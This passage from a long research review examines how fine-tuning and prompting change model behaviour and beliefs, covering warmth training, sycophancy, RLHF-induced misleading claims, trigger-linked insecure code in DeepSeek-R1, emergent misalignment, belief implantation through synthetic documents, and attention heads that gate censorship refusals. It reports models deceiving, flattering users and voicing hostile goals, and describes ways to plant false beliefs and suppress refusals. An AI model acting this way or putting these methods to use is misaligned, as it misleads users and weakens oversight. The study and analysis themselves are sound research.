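However, a cold style is not neutral, and concise replies may help a model answer factual questions. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) therefore added a version trained on the original ChatGPT replies, with no change of tone. They used 15,870 conversations from the same source and three models with about 8 billion parameters each. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, three tests that both studies used.

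| Model | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −9.0 | −5.3 |

Across the three models, accuracy fell by 6.3 points after training on the original replies and by 5.9 points after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between long chats and short factual questions, not warmth. Xie and colleagues' explanation for the safety tax would also fit, because the models were imitating another model's writing.

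The two studies can both be right. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o, and their only model that lost general ability was the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Small models may get worse after almost any training on these conversations, particularly when there are ten times as many conversations, while larger models may get worse only when the replies are warm. Shi and colleagues also did not repeat the test that produced the largest effects in the earlier study, in which a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. They measured sycophancy on matters of opinion, but the original models already agreed with the user more than 90% of the time, which left little room for an increase.

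Shi and colleagues then built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. Training on warm answers to these examples changed scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA by at most 3 points in any model. But scores on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states otherwise, fell by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 13 in DeepSeek. When the tone of the training answers varied by subject, MASK scores changed by −8, +20 and −6 points respectively. Training seems to have changed what the models were willing to say rather than what they knew. However, the MASK results are unstable. The test has only 125 questions, and training on the original ChatGPT replies had changed scores by between −26 and +32 points.

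Prompts provide cleaner evidence because they leave the weights unchanged. When Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 73.2% to 62.0%, though the instruction cannot have removed any facts from the model. The same instruction raised Llama 8B's score on school maths from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because a detailed prompt led it to work through the problems. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that warm prompts could lower accuracy, though less consistently than fine-tuning did.

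Emotional questions can lower scores even without warmth training. When Shi and colleagues added expressions of sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to medical reasoning questions, the original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%. It sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering, which counts as an error on a benchmark even if the model could have answered.

### Sycophancy in current models

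Models released in 2026 still often give in to users. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models against an AI playing users who pressed a point over five messages, for example by asking the model to call a colleague's missed deadline deliberate without any evidence of intent. An AI judge marked a conversation as a failure if the model yielded to pressure, weighed evidence unfairly or gave unearned praise. Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. About a third of the failures were severe. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them.

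These rates do not describe ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy. They generated two versions of each scenario, and if a DeepSeek model failed only one, they kept that one. They also did not compare models before and after any stage of training.

Their prompting experiment is more relevant to what the models know. An instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini's failure rate from 64.4% to 7.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%, so the models could evidently make the better judgement without further training. The instruction also made them colder. In separate conversations that tested support for the user, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, mostly because it ignored feelings the user had shared. A prompt asking for both accuracy and proportionate warmth brought Gemini's sycophancy down to 24.9% with almost no failures of support,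 although the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules.

### Training on approval

According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are more common among the answers the reward model scores highly than among the model's answers overall. Suppose 40% of a model's answers to mistaken users endorse the mistake, but 60% of its highest-scoring answers do. Training for high scores will then make agreement more common, even though nobody intended to reward it. If fewer than 40% of the highest-scoring answers endorsed the mistake, the same training would reduce sycophancy.

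Approval can also loosen the connection between what a model claims and what it takes to be true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, borrowed their term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to truth. They ask a model about a statement in multiple-choice form and take the probability of the first token of its answer as its belief, p. They then record whether the model claims in its ordinary reply that the statement is true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). The Bullshit Index is

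index = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief in statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and q is the share of statements claimed to be true. An index near 0 means that the model's claims closely follow its beliefs or, like a liar's, consistently reverse them. An index near 1 means that its claims are unrelated to its beliefs.

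Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and claims that the first two are true. Then μ₁ is 0.8, μ₀ is 0.2, σ is about 0.32 and q is 0.5, so r is 0.95 and the index is 0.05. If the model claims that the first and last are true instead, the two averages are equal and the index is 1. If it claims that the first three are true, the index is 0.27, compared with 0.05 when it claimed only the first two. Saying "true" more readily can therefore raise a model's index even when it still claims only the statements it finds most probable.

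Liang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants with private information about whether a product had the feature the customer wanted. This information confirmed the feature, ruled it out, or left the question open. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B told the customer that the product had the feature.

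| Information given to the model | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If claiming that a product has the feature counts as a hit when true and a false alarm when false, d′ fell from about 2.3 to 1.5. The criterion moved further, from about 0 to −1.2. The model had become somewhat worse at distinguishing the two cases in its claims, and much readier to claim the feature in both. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, probably in part because of the change in criterion.

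Liang and colleagues conclude that the models became uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. After RLHF, the models claimed features more often at a given level of belief, especially where belief was low, which supports the view that their claims shifted relative to their beliefs. The index cannot show whether the beliefs stayed the same, because it measures only how closely claims follow them. The estimate of belief is also a model output, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning distorts the probabilities of multiple-choice answers. A probe trained on activations would therefore be a useful independent check. The experiment also does not test whether RLHF alters stored knowledge, because the relevant facts were in the prompt.

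The effect also appeared outside shopping, but it was weaker. In the shopping tests, four kinds of misleading language, including vague qualifiers and true statements chosen to mislead, rose in frequency by 27% to 58%. Their frequency rose by 8% to 10% across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, and by 4% to 10% on political questions. An AI judge identified the misleading language, and people who rated the same answers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict.

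### Insecure code for Tibet

Political restriction might also affect unrelated work. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of the full DeepSeek-R1, run without the filters of DeepSeek's app. The security company combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. An AI judge rated the security of the code.

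When the prompt didn't describe who the code was for, 19% of R1's answers contained severe security flaws. When it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurs also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some of these cases it had already drafted a detailed plan in its reasoning, so it could evidently do the task.

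The evidence for the code flaws is thin. The main example combines an industrial control system with a location in Tibet, and CrowdStrike does not give the rate for such a system with no location, so the increase may not come from the mention of Tibet. Each description produced 250 answers, so the two rates correspond to about 48 and 68 flawed programs. A difference that large would arise by chance in about 3% of comparisons, so three or four would be expected among 120 comparisons even if no description had any effect. A consistent increase across Tibet, Falun Gong and the Uyghurs would be harder to attribute to chance, but CrowdStrike does not publish the rates needed to check for one, or explain how it allowed for the number of comparisons.

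CrowdStrike also did not test a version of R1 without political restrictions. It ran two Western models but gives their flaw rates only for prompts without descriptions, so readers cannot tell whether the descriptions made their code worse too. A person checked the AI judge on 85 answers and found that it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. That is accurate enough to detect a large effect, but some descriptions could have affected the judge's errors as well as the code. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has an interest in finding such flaws, but it published its method in enough detail for others to try to replicate the result.

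*gersonkroiz's Shortform* describes a small, informal replication attempt that used two of the trigger phrases and a control, with five runs of each of 20 tasks. An AI judge found no noticeable difference, either on CrowdStrike's five-point scale or when answering simpler yes-or-no questions about particular flaws. But with only 100 answers per phrase, the test would miss an increase of 8 percentage points more often than not. gersonkroiz also notes that the original account omits many details of the design. The effect therefore remains unconfirmed, and this attempt is too small to refute it.

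CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that political training may have linked words such as "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics, which then affected everything the model did when those words appeared. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, CrowdStrike also found nearly twice as many flaws as usual in code for the Islamic State. This complicates the political explanation, because most developers would want a model to be reluctant to help that group, and ordinary safety training could therefore have a similar effect. Rare place names might also worsen the code by making a prompt less like those from which the model learned to write good code.

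### Narrow training with broad effects

CrowdStrike based its suggestion on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model then advocated eradicating humans and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Other researchers have since produced the effect in models of many sizes, using bad medical advice and other narrow datasets.

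Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable, and a judge may mistake incoherent or incompetent answers for malicious ones. Domingues and colleagues therefore trained eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and excluded test questions from the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with harmless answers. These controls showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour, so fine-tuning on those subjects was not enough to cause it. Models with the same overall rate of misalignment could behave very differently. The researchers measured eight behaviours, including hallucination and sycophancy, either of which could lower a model's accuracy without making it hostile.

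Training that targets only refusals can also have broad effects. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, trained two models with about 7 billion parameters to stop refusing requests on one subject. They lowered the probability of the models' own refusals and supplied no harmful answers to imitate. The table shows the results, in percentages, for training on general safety prompts.

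| Measure | Mistral, before → after | Qwen 2.5, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, safety prompts (the target) | 94.0 → 36.6 | 98.0 → 18.3 |
| Refusals, cybersecurity | 67.0 → 10.0 | 93.0 → 13.0 |
| Refusals, bias | 96.5 → 39.5 | 100.0 → 62.0 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 59.1 → 58.0 | 71.7 → 71.5 |

The models refused less often on subjects that the training had not covered, while their general knowledge barely changed. The second result is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose versions of the models that lost little on a sample of MMLU subjects. When they targeted cybersecurity instead, the effect was narrower. Mistral's refusals of safety prompts fell from 94% to 64%, but its refusals of prompts about bias hardly changed. In the original model's activations, the direction for safety overlapped with those for most other subjects, whereas the direction for cybersecurity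 overlapped mainly with the one for safety. Two subjects are too few to establish that overlap predicts how far the effect spreads.

In this study, "misalignment" means only that the models refused less, which is much milder than praising violence. Mushtaq and colleagues also removed refusals rather than adding them, so their results do not show that training a model to refuse political questions would affect its other behaviour.

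Removing a model's refusals altogether can lead to larger changes in its character. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examines models trained to comply with every request, which researchers use to test for dangerous capabilities. One of them, Jinx 32B, told users to take dangerous or criminal actions and expressed a wish for world domination. A helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 was misaligned much more rarely, and usually expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Most of the models tested endorsed users' delusions, an error nobody had trained them to make. Many also stopped expressing sympathy when a user mentioned a bereavement or a breakup.

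The researchers reproduced many of these problems by training three other models to comply with harmful requests. Training on harmless examples instead did not cause serious misalignment. Adding questions and answers about the character of a helpful-only assistant reduced most of the side effects, though the models still often endorsed delusions.

Removing the refusal mechanism from a Qwen model stopped it from declining questions sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, but its answers often strongly favoured the party. The slant therefore did not depend on the refusal mechanism.

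### Damage, associations or a changed character

If fine-tuning only caused general damage, a model's answers should get worse whatever the prompt mentioned, and training on similar but harmless text should do comparable damage. Shi and colleagues' results for small models fit this description. General damage is a poor explanation for emergent misalignment, because training on matched harmless datasets did not produce it, and for the errors of the larger warm models, because training on cold replies did not cause them. It could not explain CrowdStrike's result either, since the same weights produced the code with and without the trigger words.

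If learned associations cause the effect, it should depend on a cue. A model might have learned to link sadness with reassurance, or Falun Gong with hostility. This would explain why expressions of sadness widened the gap between warm and original models while happiness and anger made no significant difference. This explanation is also the easiest to fit to any result after the fact, because almost any word could have acquired some association in training. Emergent misalignment usually appears without a special cue, but Domingues and colleagues cite models that behave well in standard tests and become misaligned when the context resembles their training data or contains another trigger.

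If fine-tuning changes the model's character, it would affect many tasks at once. On this account, examples of insecure code imply an author who does not care about harming people, and the model then answers other questions as that author might. Domingues and colleagues cite studies that found directions in activation space for a misaligned persona, which researchers could use to strengthen or weaken the behaviour. The improvement from character training in helpful-only models also supports this account, although that training taught some of the desired answers directly. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest something similar for warmth. People often soften or withhold the truth to preserve a relationship, so a model that learns to write like a warm person may pick up that habit. The model would still be learning an association, but it would link a way of speaking with a way of treating the truth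 rather than a single word with a bad answer.

More than one of these accounts could be true. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have supported each explanation of emergent misalignment with different data and models, so nobody can yet compare them fairly. The accounts may also differ in what they imply about a model's beliefs. A warm model that agrees the Earth is flat may be more like Sturgeon and colleagues' historical personas, whose representations of the facts hardly changed, than like their misaligned models, but Ibrahim and colleagues tested only the warm model's answers.

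## Training that does change factual beliefs

Slocum and colleagues deliberately tried to change what a model believes, unlike developers who train a model to be warmer, and then measured how far they succeeded. Their experiments show what a changed belief looks like and which training data produce one.

### Twenty-four false claims

Slocum and colleagues chose 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility, because a model's belief in an obscure fact should be easier to change than its belief in a law of physics.

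| Grade | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Plausible earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what happened |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
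| Blatant falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science |

For each claim, the researchers prepared a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true, including supporting reasons and consequences. They then tried three ways of making a model believe the claim. Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

The simplest method was a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before a conversation. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 of these, arguing for the claim as persuasively as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one.

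Mechanistic editing changes selected weights directly. The researchers used AlphaEdit, which treats a weight matrix as a table of associations. It links the model's activation for a subject, such as the best temperature for baking cakes, to 450°F instead of 350°F. Each edit changes one link, so the researchers split every description into single-sentence claims.

The third way was synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on many generated documents that all treat the claim as true. A language model listed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, proposed specific documents of each type, then wrote and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, at a cost of roughly $80 per claim. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama with LoRA to predict all this text, as in pretraining. They also started each synthetic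 document with a tag that Llama received as input but was not trained to predict. Without the tag and the web pages, Llama brought up the claim too often in unrelated conversations.

### From a direct question to a debate

The claim that cakes bake at 450°F shows how the tests differ in difficulty. The easiest is a direct question about how hot the oven should be. The answer appears many times in the training documents, so a model could pass by repeating it.

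In the coding task, the model writes a program for a smart oven. A model that has only learned to give a certain reply might still set the default for cakes to 350°F, while one that believes the claim should set it to 450°F. Estimating a bakery's maintenance budget takes more steps, because the model has to infer that hotter ovens wear out sooner and that bakeries therefore spend more on repairs. The question need not mention temperature.

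In the debate, Claude 4 Sonnet spends four turns pointing out contradictions and trying to persuade the model that the claim is false. It might object that a cake at 450°F would burn on the outside before the middle had set. Training text can supply replies to such objections. One generated conversation about cakes includes the explanation that the higher temperature gives a dark crust and makes the cake rise quickly and evenly. A model trained on such text can give reasons for the temperature as well as state it.

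The researchers also used SDF to implant the claim in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. In one example, its reasoning included 350°F as common advice but still settled on 450°F. Changing a model's belief therefore doesn't require making it forget the old one.

Claude 4 Sonnet also judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false version. The researchers left out ambiguous answers, so the rate of belief is a share of the clear answers only.

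### Which claims survived a challenge

Prompting and SDF both led Llama to use the false claims in practical tasks and estimates, although less reliably when the claims were blatantly false. AlphaEdit generally did not. It often implanted only part of a claim, and supplying many rewordings of each part did not consistently help. AlphaEdit works best with short subjects and objects. A complicated claim needs context to identify what it is about, and the extra words make the activation that AlphaEdit edits less distinct.

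The SDF model held to false claims under challenge more firmly than the prompted model did. One such claim was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, by 52% to 48%. In fact, they rejected it, with 59% against. When warned that someone had just trained them on something false, the prompted and edited models correctly answered that the amendment had failed, but the SDF model still said it had passed and gave the false margin. In the debate, the SDF model answered each objection with more details from the invented story, while the prompted model eventually conceded that its account had problems.

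Longer reasoning did not help much either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and made it reason for longer about whether its knowledge was reliable. The rate of false answers hardly changed as the reasoning grew to about 1,200 tokens, and the model changed its position partway through at most 10% of the time. Beyond that length, it mostly repeated itself. They acknowledge that developers may not have trained current models to question their own beliefs, so a model with that training might do better.

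Another test raised the stakes to distinguish belief from pretence. The researchers instructed the original Llama to pretend that a claim was true, and it often gave the false answer to ordinary questions. They then put the pretending model and the SDF model in scenarios where a wrong answer would cause harm. For subtle falsehoods and plausible earlier events, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model.

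The SDF models often accepted the truth over their implanted beliefs when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of it. But the original model was about as ready to accept a false account from the same source, so this result is better evidence of how far models trust search results than of how strong the implanted beliefs were.

### What the probes found

For their main internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on layer 35 activations from Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 true and false statements about whether things belong to categories such as companies or plants. They then paired each multiple-choice question about an implanted claim with its true answer and with its false one. The rate of implanted belief is the share of questions for which the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

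By this measure, SDF made most claims look true and the facts they replaced look false, with exceptions mainly among the most blatantly false claims. But prompting also made claims look true at a high rate, even though the prompted model often gave them up when challenged. A standard probe may therefore respond to whatever a model accepts at that moment. When the researchers repeated the measurement with an instruction to scrutinise its beliefs, the rate fell further for the prompted model than for the SDF model, which fits the behavioural results.

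They also designed a stricter test to find any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The implanted true claims were needed as a control because a probe could otherwise succeed just by recognising material from recent synthetic documents.

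These probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about plausible earlier events. When the researchers removed the true implanted claims, which made detection easier, the probes caught more of the false claims about earlier events, but two of these still looked largely true.

The claims about later events are weak evidence that a belief changed, because the original model had no contrary belief to replace and already found many of the claims plausible. The researchers had started from surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the false version, in which nothing happened, seemed more likely. The three earlier events are the clearest cases in which SDF apparently replaced one belief with another and left no difference that a linear probe could find. Three claims in a small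 model are enough to show that this can happen, but not to show how often it does.

### Why blatant falsehoods stay brittle

The model that had learned the false law of gravity through SDF used it to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text asserting the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false. Schwitzgebel's term "in-between believing" seems to fit this case.

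A blatant falsehood is harder to teach a model than an obscure one because it contradicts more of the pretraining text. Textbooks, calculations of orbits and accounts of the tides all support the real law of gravity, and training on 40,000 documents can replace only some of those connections. A question that draws on one of the others may lead the model to use the real law again.

The way results varied with plausibility is consistent with this explanation. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the original model assigned to the false answer relative to the true one. On most tests, this measure predicted about 60% of the variation in how well SDF worked. The model's own rating of a claim's plausibility was a much weaker predictor. Blatantly false claims also needed more varied training documents. When the researchers kept the amount of training constant but used 2,000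 different documents instead of 40,000, SDF worked almost as well for the more plausible claims, but for one blatantly false claim, the rate of false answers to open questions fell from 80% to 50%.

To find out why the strict probes could recognise implanted falsehoods, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break one such probe into features. Some features responded to conspiracy theories and false statements about geography. Another responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon, so the model may represent some implanted claims as hypothetical.

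Other features responded to whether something was normal or expected. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have detected this difference. A model's internal representation of a claim can therefore differ because of how the training documents were written, even if the model accepts the claim.

### State-scripted news

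Governments also publish large amounts of text with a consistent message, and some of it reaches training datasets. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset, overlapped substantially with text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but the share reached 24% among those that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions.

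To test the effect of such text, they continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one version on newspaper articles scripted by the government, a second on other state-controlled media articles from the same years and on similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then fine-tuned all three on the same English instructions. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics, asked in Chinese, with those of a model that had received only the fine-tuning.

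After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government in nearly 80% of comparisons. Training on unscripted news or web pages also made answers more favourable, but by less, so learning more Chinese does not explain the whole effect. The researchers also asked the original model and the versions trained on 64,000 examples whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on web pages said it is. The model trained on unscripted news denied it and described a hybrid system. The model trained on scripted news called China a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy".

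These results show that the training changed the models' answers, but it is less clear whether it changed their beliefs. "People's democracy" is the party's own term, and a model could learn to produce it after the words "China" and "autocracy" without drawing any conclusions from it. Waight and colleagues measured only how favourable the answers were. They did not challenge the models, look for effects on practical tasks or examine activations. Some of the 144 questions also called for evaluations, and a model can give a more favourable evaluation without accepting any new fact.

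The results in other languages are mixed. Training on scripted Chinese news also shifted answers in other languages, so the models had learned more than a set of Chinese sentences. But the shift was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with the training text, and smaller in Korean. When Slocum and colleagues implanted claims with English documents, the models gave the false answers as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. The effect of the scripted news therefore seems more closely tied to wording than the effect of the English documents, although the two studies used different models and Llama 2 was weak in most languages other than English.

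A better test would use questions about consequences that the articles never mention. A model that believed China was a democracy in the usual sense should expect an opposition party to be able to win a national election, while a model that had learned only the phrase probably would not.

The order of training may also exaggerate the effect, because the models were trained on the scripted articles after all their original pretraining text, and later examples tend to have more influence. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and do not claim that it reproduces how companies train their models. They found a similar pattern in commercial models. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and chose the Chinese answer as more favourable 75% of the time. For questions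 about other subjects, the figure was 53%. Some of a model's slant in Chinese may therefore come from pretraining, in which case the model may have no contrary belief to withhold.

### New facts and hallucination

Earlier work suggested that fine-tuning was a poor way to teach a model facts. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned models to answer questions from memory and varied how many of the examples contained facts the models did not already know. The models learned these examples much more slowly than examples that matched what they knew. As the models eventually learned the new facts, their tendency to make up false answers rose linearly. The researchers concluded that models acquire most of their facts in pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts more efficiently.

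Later research examined how this happens. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), one study found that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it cannot answer, it imitates the training answers to questions it could not answer at the time. Another found that after a model learns a new fact, it is more likely to produce the name in the answer, even in irrelevant contexts.

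Slocum and colleagues saw something similar with SDF. When they implanted a claim about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, the model could mention the drug when asked about careers in health policy. The tag and the ordinary web pages reduced such intrusions but did not eliminate them. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs also often revealed the implanted claim.

SDF shows that the 2024 conclusion underestimated what fine-tuning can teach. Training on thousands of documents about one claim can implant it deeply, even when it contradicts what the model learned before. The warning about hallucination still matters for behavioural training, because example answers often contain incidental facts that the model does not know. This could be one reason Shi and colleagues' small models became less accurate after being trained to imitate ChatGPT's replies.

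### Which training data move beliefs

Slocum and colleagues changed one feature of the synthetic documents at a time and found that implanting a claim depended most on whether the documents agreed with the description of the invented world and supported the claim directly. The documents' realism mattered much less. It made no difference whether they attributed the claim to real institutions, fictional ones or none.

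False beliefs usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, a range that includes Waight and colleagues' 6,400 articles. On direct questions, training on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on 40,000 varied documents, but the varied documents made the model much more likely to use the claim in related tasks. A narrow dataset can therefore produce a model that reliably gives the new answer when asked directly but rarely uses it elsewhere.

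Labelling the documents as false did surprisingly little to stop training from implanting their claims. The researchers put a notice at the top of each document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. Llama could recognise the notice when asked about it, but training on the documents still implanted all but the blatantly false claims about as well as it had without the notice.

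Training on generated conversations between a user and an assistant implanted claims as effectively as training on documents when the model learned to predict both sides. Training only on the assistant's replies, as developers normally do, produced weaker beliefs. GPT-4.1 also strongly adopted false claims after training on conversations, so behavioural fine-tuning could in principle change beliefs if its examples had the right content.

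Most behavioural fine-tuning data does not teach a factual claim. A refusal contains no claim about its subject, and a neutral answer on tax policy only describes what each side argues. Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep the facts the same when it made replies warmer. The one-line refusals in DirectRefusal are consistent, but they have almost no variety and no factual message.

Political censorship is the most likely exception, because censored models sometimes assert falsehoods. If a developer's examples gave the same false account of an event in essays, timelines and translations, the training would resemble SDF. The model would be most likely to believe a false account of an obscure event, since little of its earlier training data would contradict it. Casademunt and colleagues recovered many censored facts, which shows that training had not erased them, but their list included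 only facts that GPT-4.1-mini also knew.

Training on false claims may not change a model's beliefs if the model learns the claims as part of a role. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama on conversations that began with an instruction saying that a set of claims was false and that the model must pretend they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model did not believe the claims. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary truthful behaviour. Putting the same instruction at the top of training documents weakened the beliefs but did not fully prevent them.

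Sturgeon and colleagues' historical personas fit this pattern, since training on 300 in-character answers changed how the models responded but hardly changed their representations of the facts. Censorship examples do not normally tell a model to pretend, but a model that has already learned what happened in Tiananmen Square might still learn the official answer as a role. That would explain why censored models can often classify their own answers as false. If the pretraining data barely covered an event, the official account would conflict with nothing the model had learned, so the model would be less likely to learn that account as a role.

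## Whether a constraint can be separated from the knowledge it governs

If a censored model has learned the official account of an event as a role and still has the facts, something in its computation must determine which of them appears in the answer. Frank proposes three stages. The model detects that a prompt is about a sensitive subject, routes it to a policy learned in post-training, such as refusing or giving the party's account, and then generates an answer that follows it. A developer could add or remove a constraint without changing the knowledge it governs if these stages use separate components, but not if they share components.

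Frank's comparison of four small models shows that detecting political sensitivity does not determine how a model responds. Probes detected this sensitivity in all four, but the models answered the same 32 questions in Chinese very differently. The table gives the results of a human review, in percentages. An answer could fall into more than one category.

| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
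|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 94 | 12 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 88 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Phi-4-mini | 34 | 9 | 59 | 0 |

These differences fit the three-stage account, but they could also arise if the models had learned different facts in pretraining. Frank calls the stages a descriptive framework and acknowledges that other internal arrangements could produce the same results.

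### A gate and its amplifiers

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) examined the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B to find the components that do the routing. The main tests used 120 pairs of prompts, each with one politically sensitive prompt and a similar harmless one. The signal that distinguishes sensitive prompts from harmless ones forms at layers 15 and 16, a little under halfway through the network.

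Frank first measured how strongly each head directly raised the scores of words that begin a refusal. The heads with the largest effects were near the end of the network, where an earlier decision would show up. To find where the decision began, Frank swapped a head's activations between the two prompts in a pair and measured the effect on the probability of an ordinary answer. Putting the harmless prompt's activations into the sensitive run tests whether the head's signal is necessary to make an ordinary answer less likely, and the reverse swap tests whether it is sufficient. Of the ten heads Frank tested, head 17 in layer 17 had the strongest combined effect.

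Frank calls this head a gate. It attends to the sensitive word in sensitive prompts and to punctuation in the matching harmless ones. Heads 4 and 7 in layer 22 and head 2 in layer 23 act as amplifiers that strengthen the signal towards refusal. They attend mostly to formatting, so they seem to rely on the gate to identify the subject. Disabling the gate weakened the direct contribution of five of six later heads.

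Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B showed a similar order. The table gives the effect of each swap as a percentage of the original difference between sensitive and harmless prompts.

| Model | Layer of the gate | Removing the gate's signal | Adding the gate's signal | Later heads weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

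The effects are small but well beyond chance. In Qwen3-8B, none of 10,000 random reshufflings of the data matched the gate's combined effect. Attention heads are only part of the mechanism. The feed-forward networks supplied about 23% of the direct push towards refusal, and Frank has not yet broken down their contribution.

No single head controls whether a model refuses. Human raters judged Phi-4-mini's answers to samples of 33 harmful requests. The unmodified model refused all 33. It refused 32 when Frank suppressed the gate, but only 8 when Frank suppressed ten heads in several layers. In Gemma, suppressing a whole group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29. For Qwen3-8B, the evidence mostly concerns an internal tendency towards refusal rather than actual refusals, since the model refused only 9 out of 120 political prompts, eight of them about Tiananmen.

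Another test suggests the gate depends on timely detection. When Frank presented prompts in an unfamiliar code, the sensitive signal weakened in all three models, and they mostly treated the prompts as puzzles. Restoring the gate's usual activation in Phi-4-mini raised refusals from zero to 58 in 120 attempts, according to an automated count, but the same test produced no refusals in Qwen3-8B. In Phi-4-mini, a signal from one head could trigger a policy the model already had, although suppressing that head barely affected refusals of ordinary prompts.

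### What remained when the political direction was suppressed

Locating a route does not show whether the model would retain the facts without it. In the earlier study, Frank tested this by suppressing the political-sensitivity direction in four models and examining their answers. The table gives the combined results for GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini, with 32 answers in each condition.

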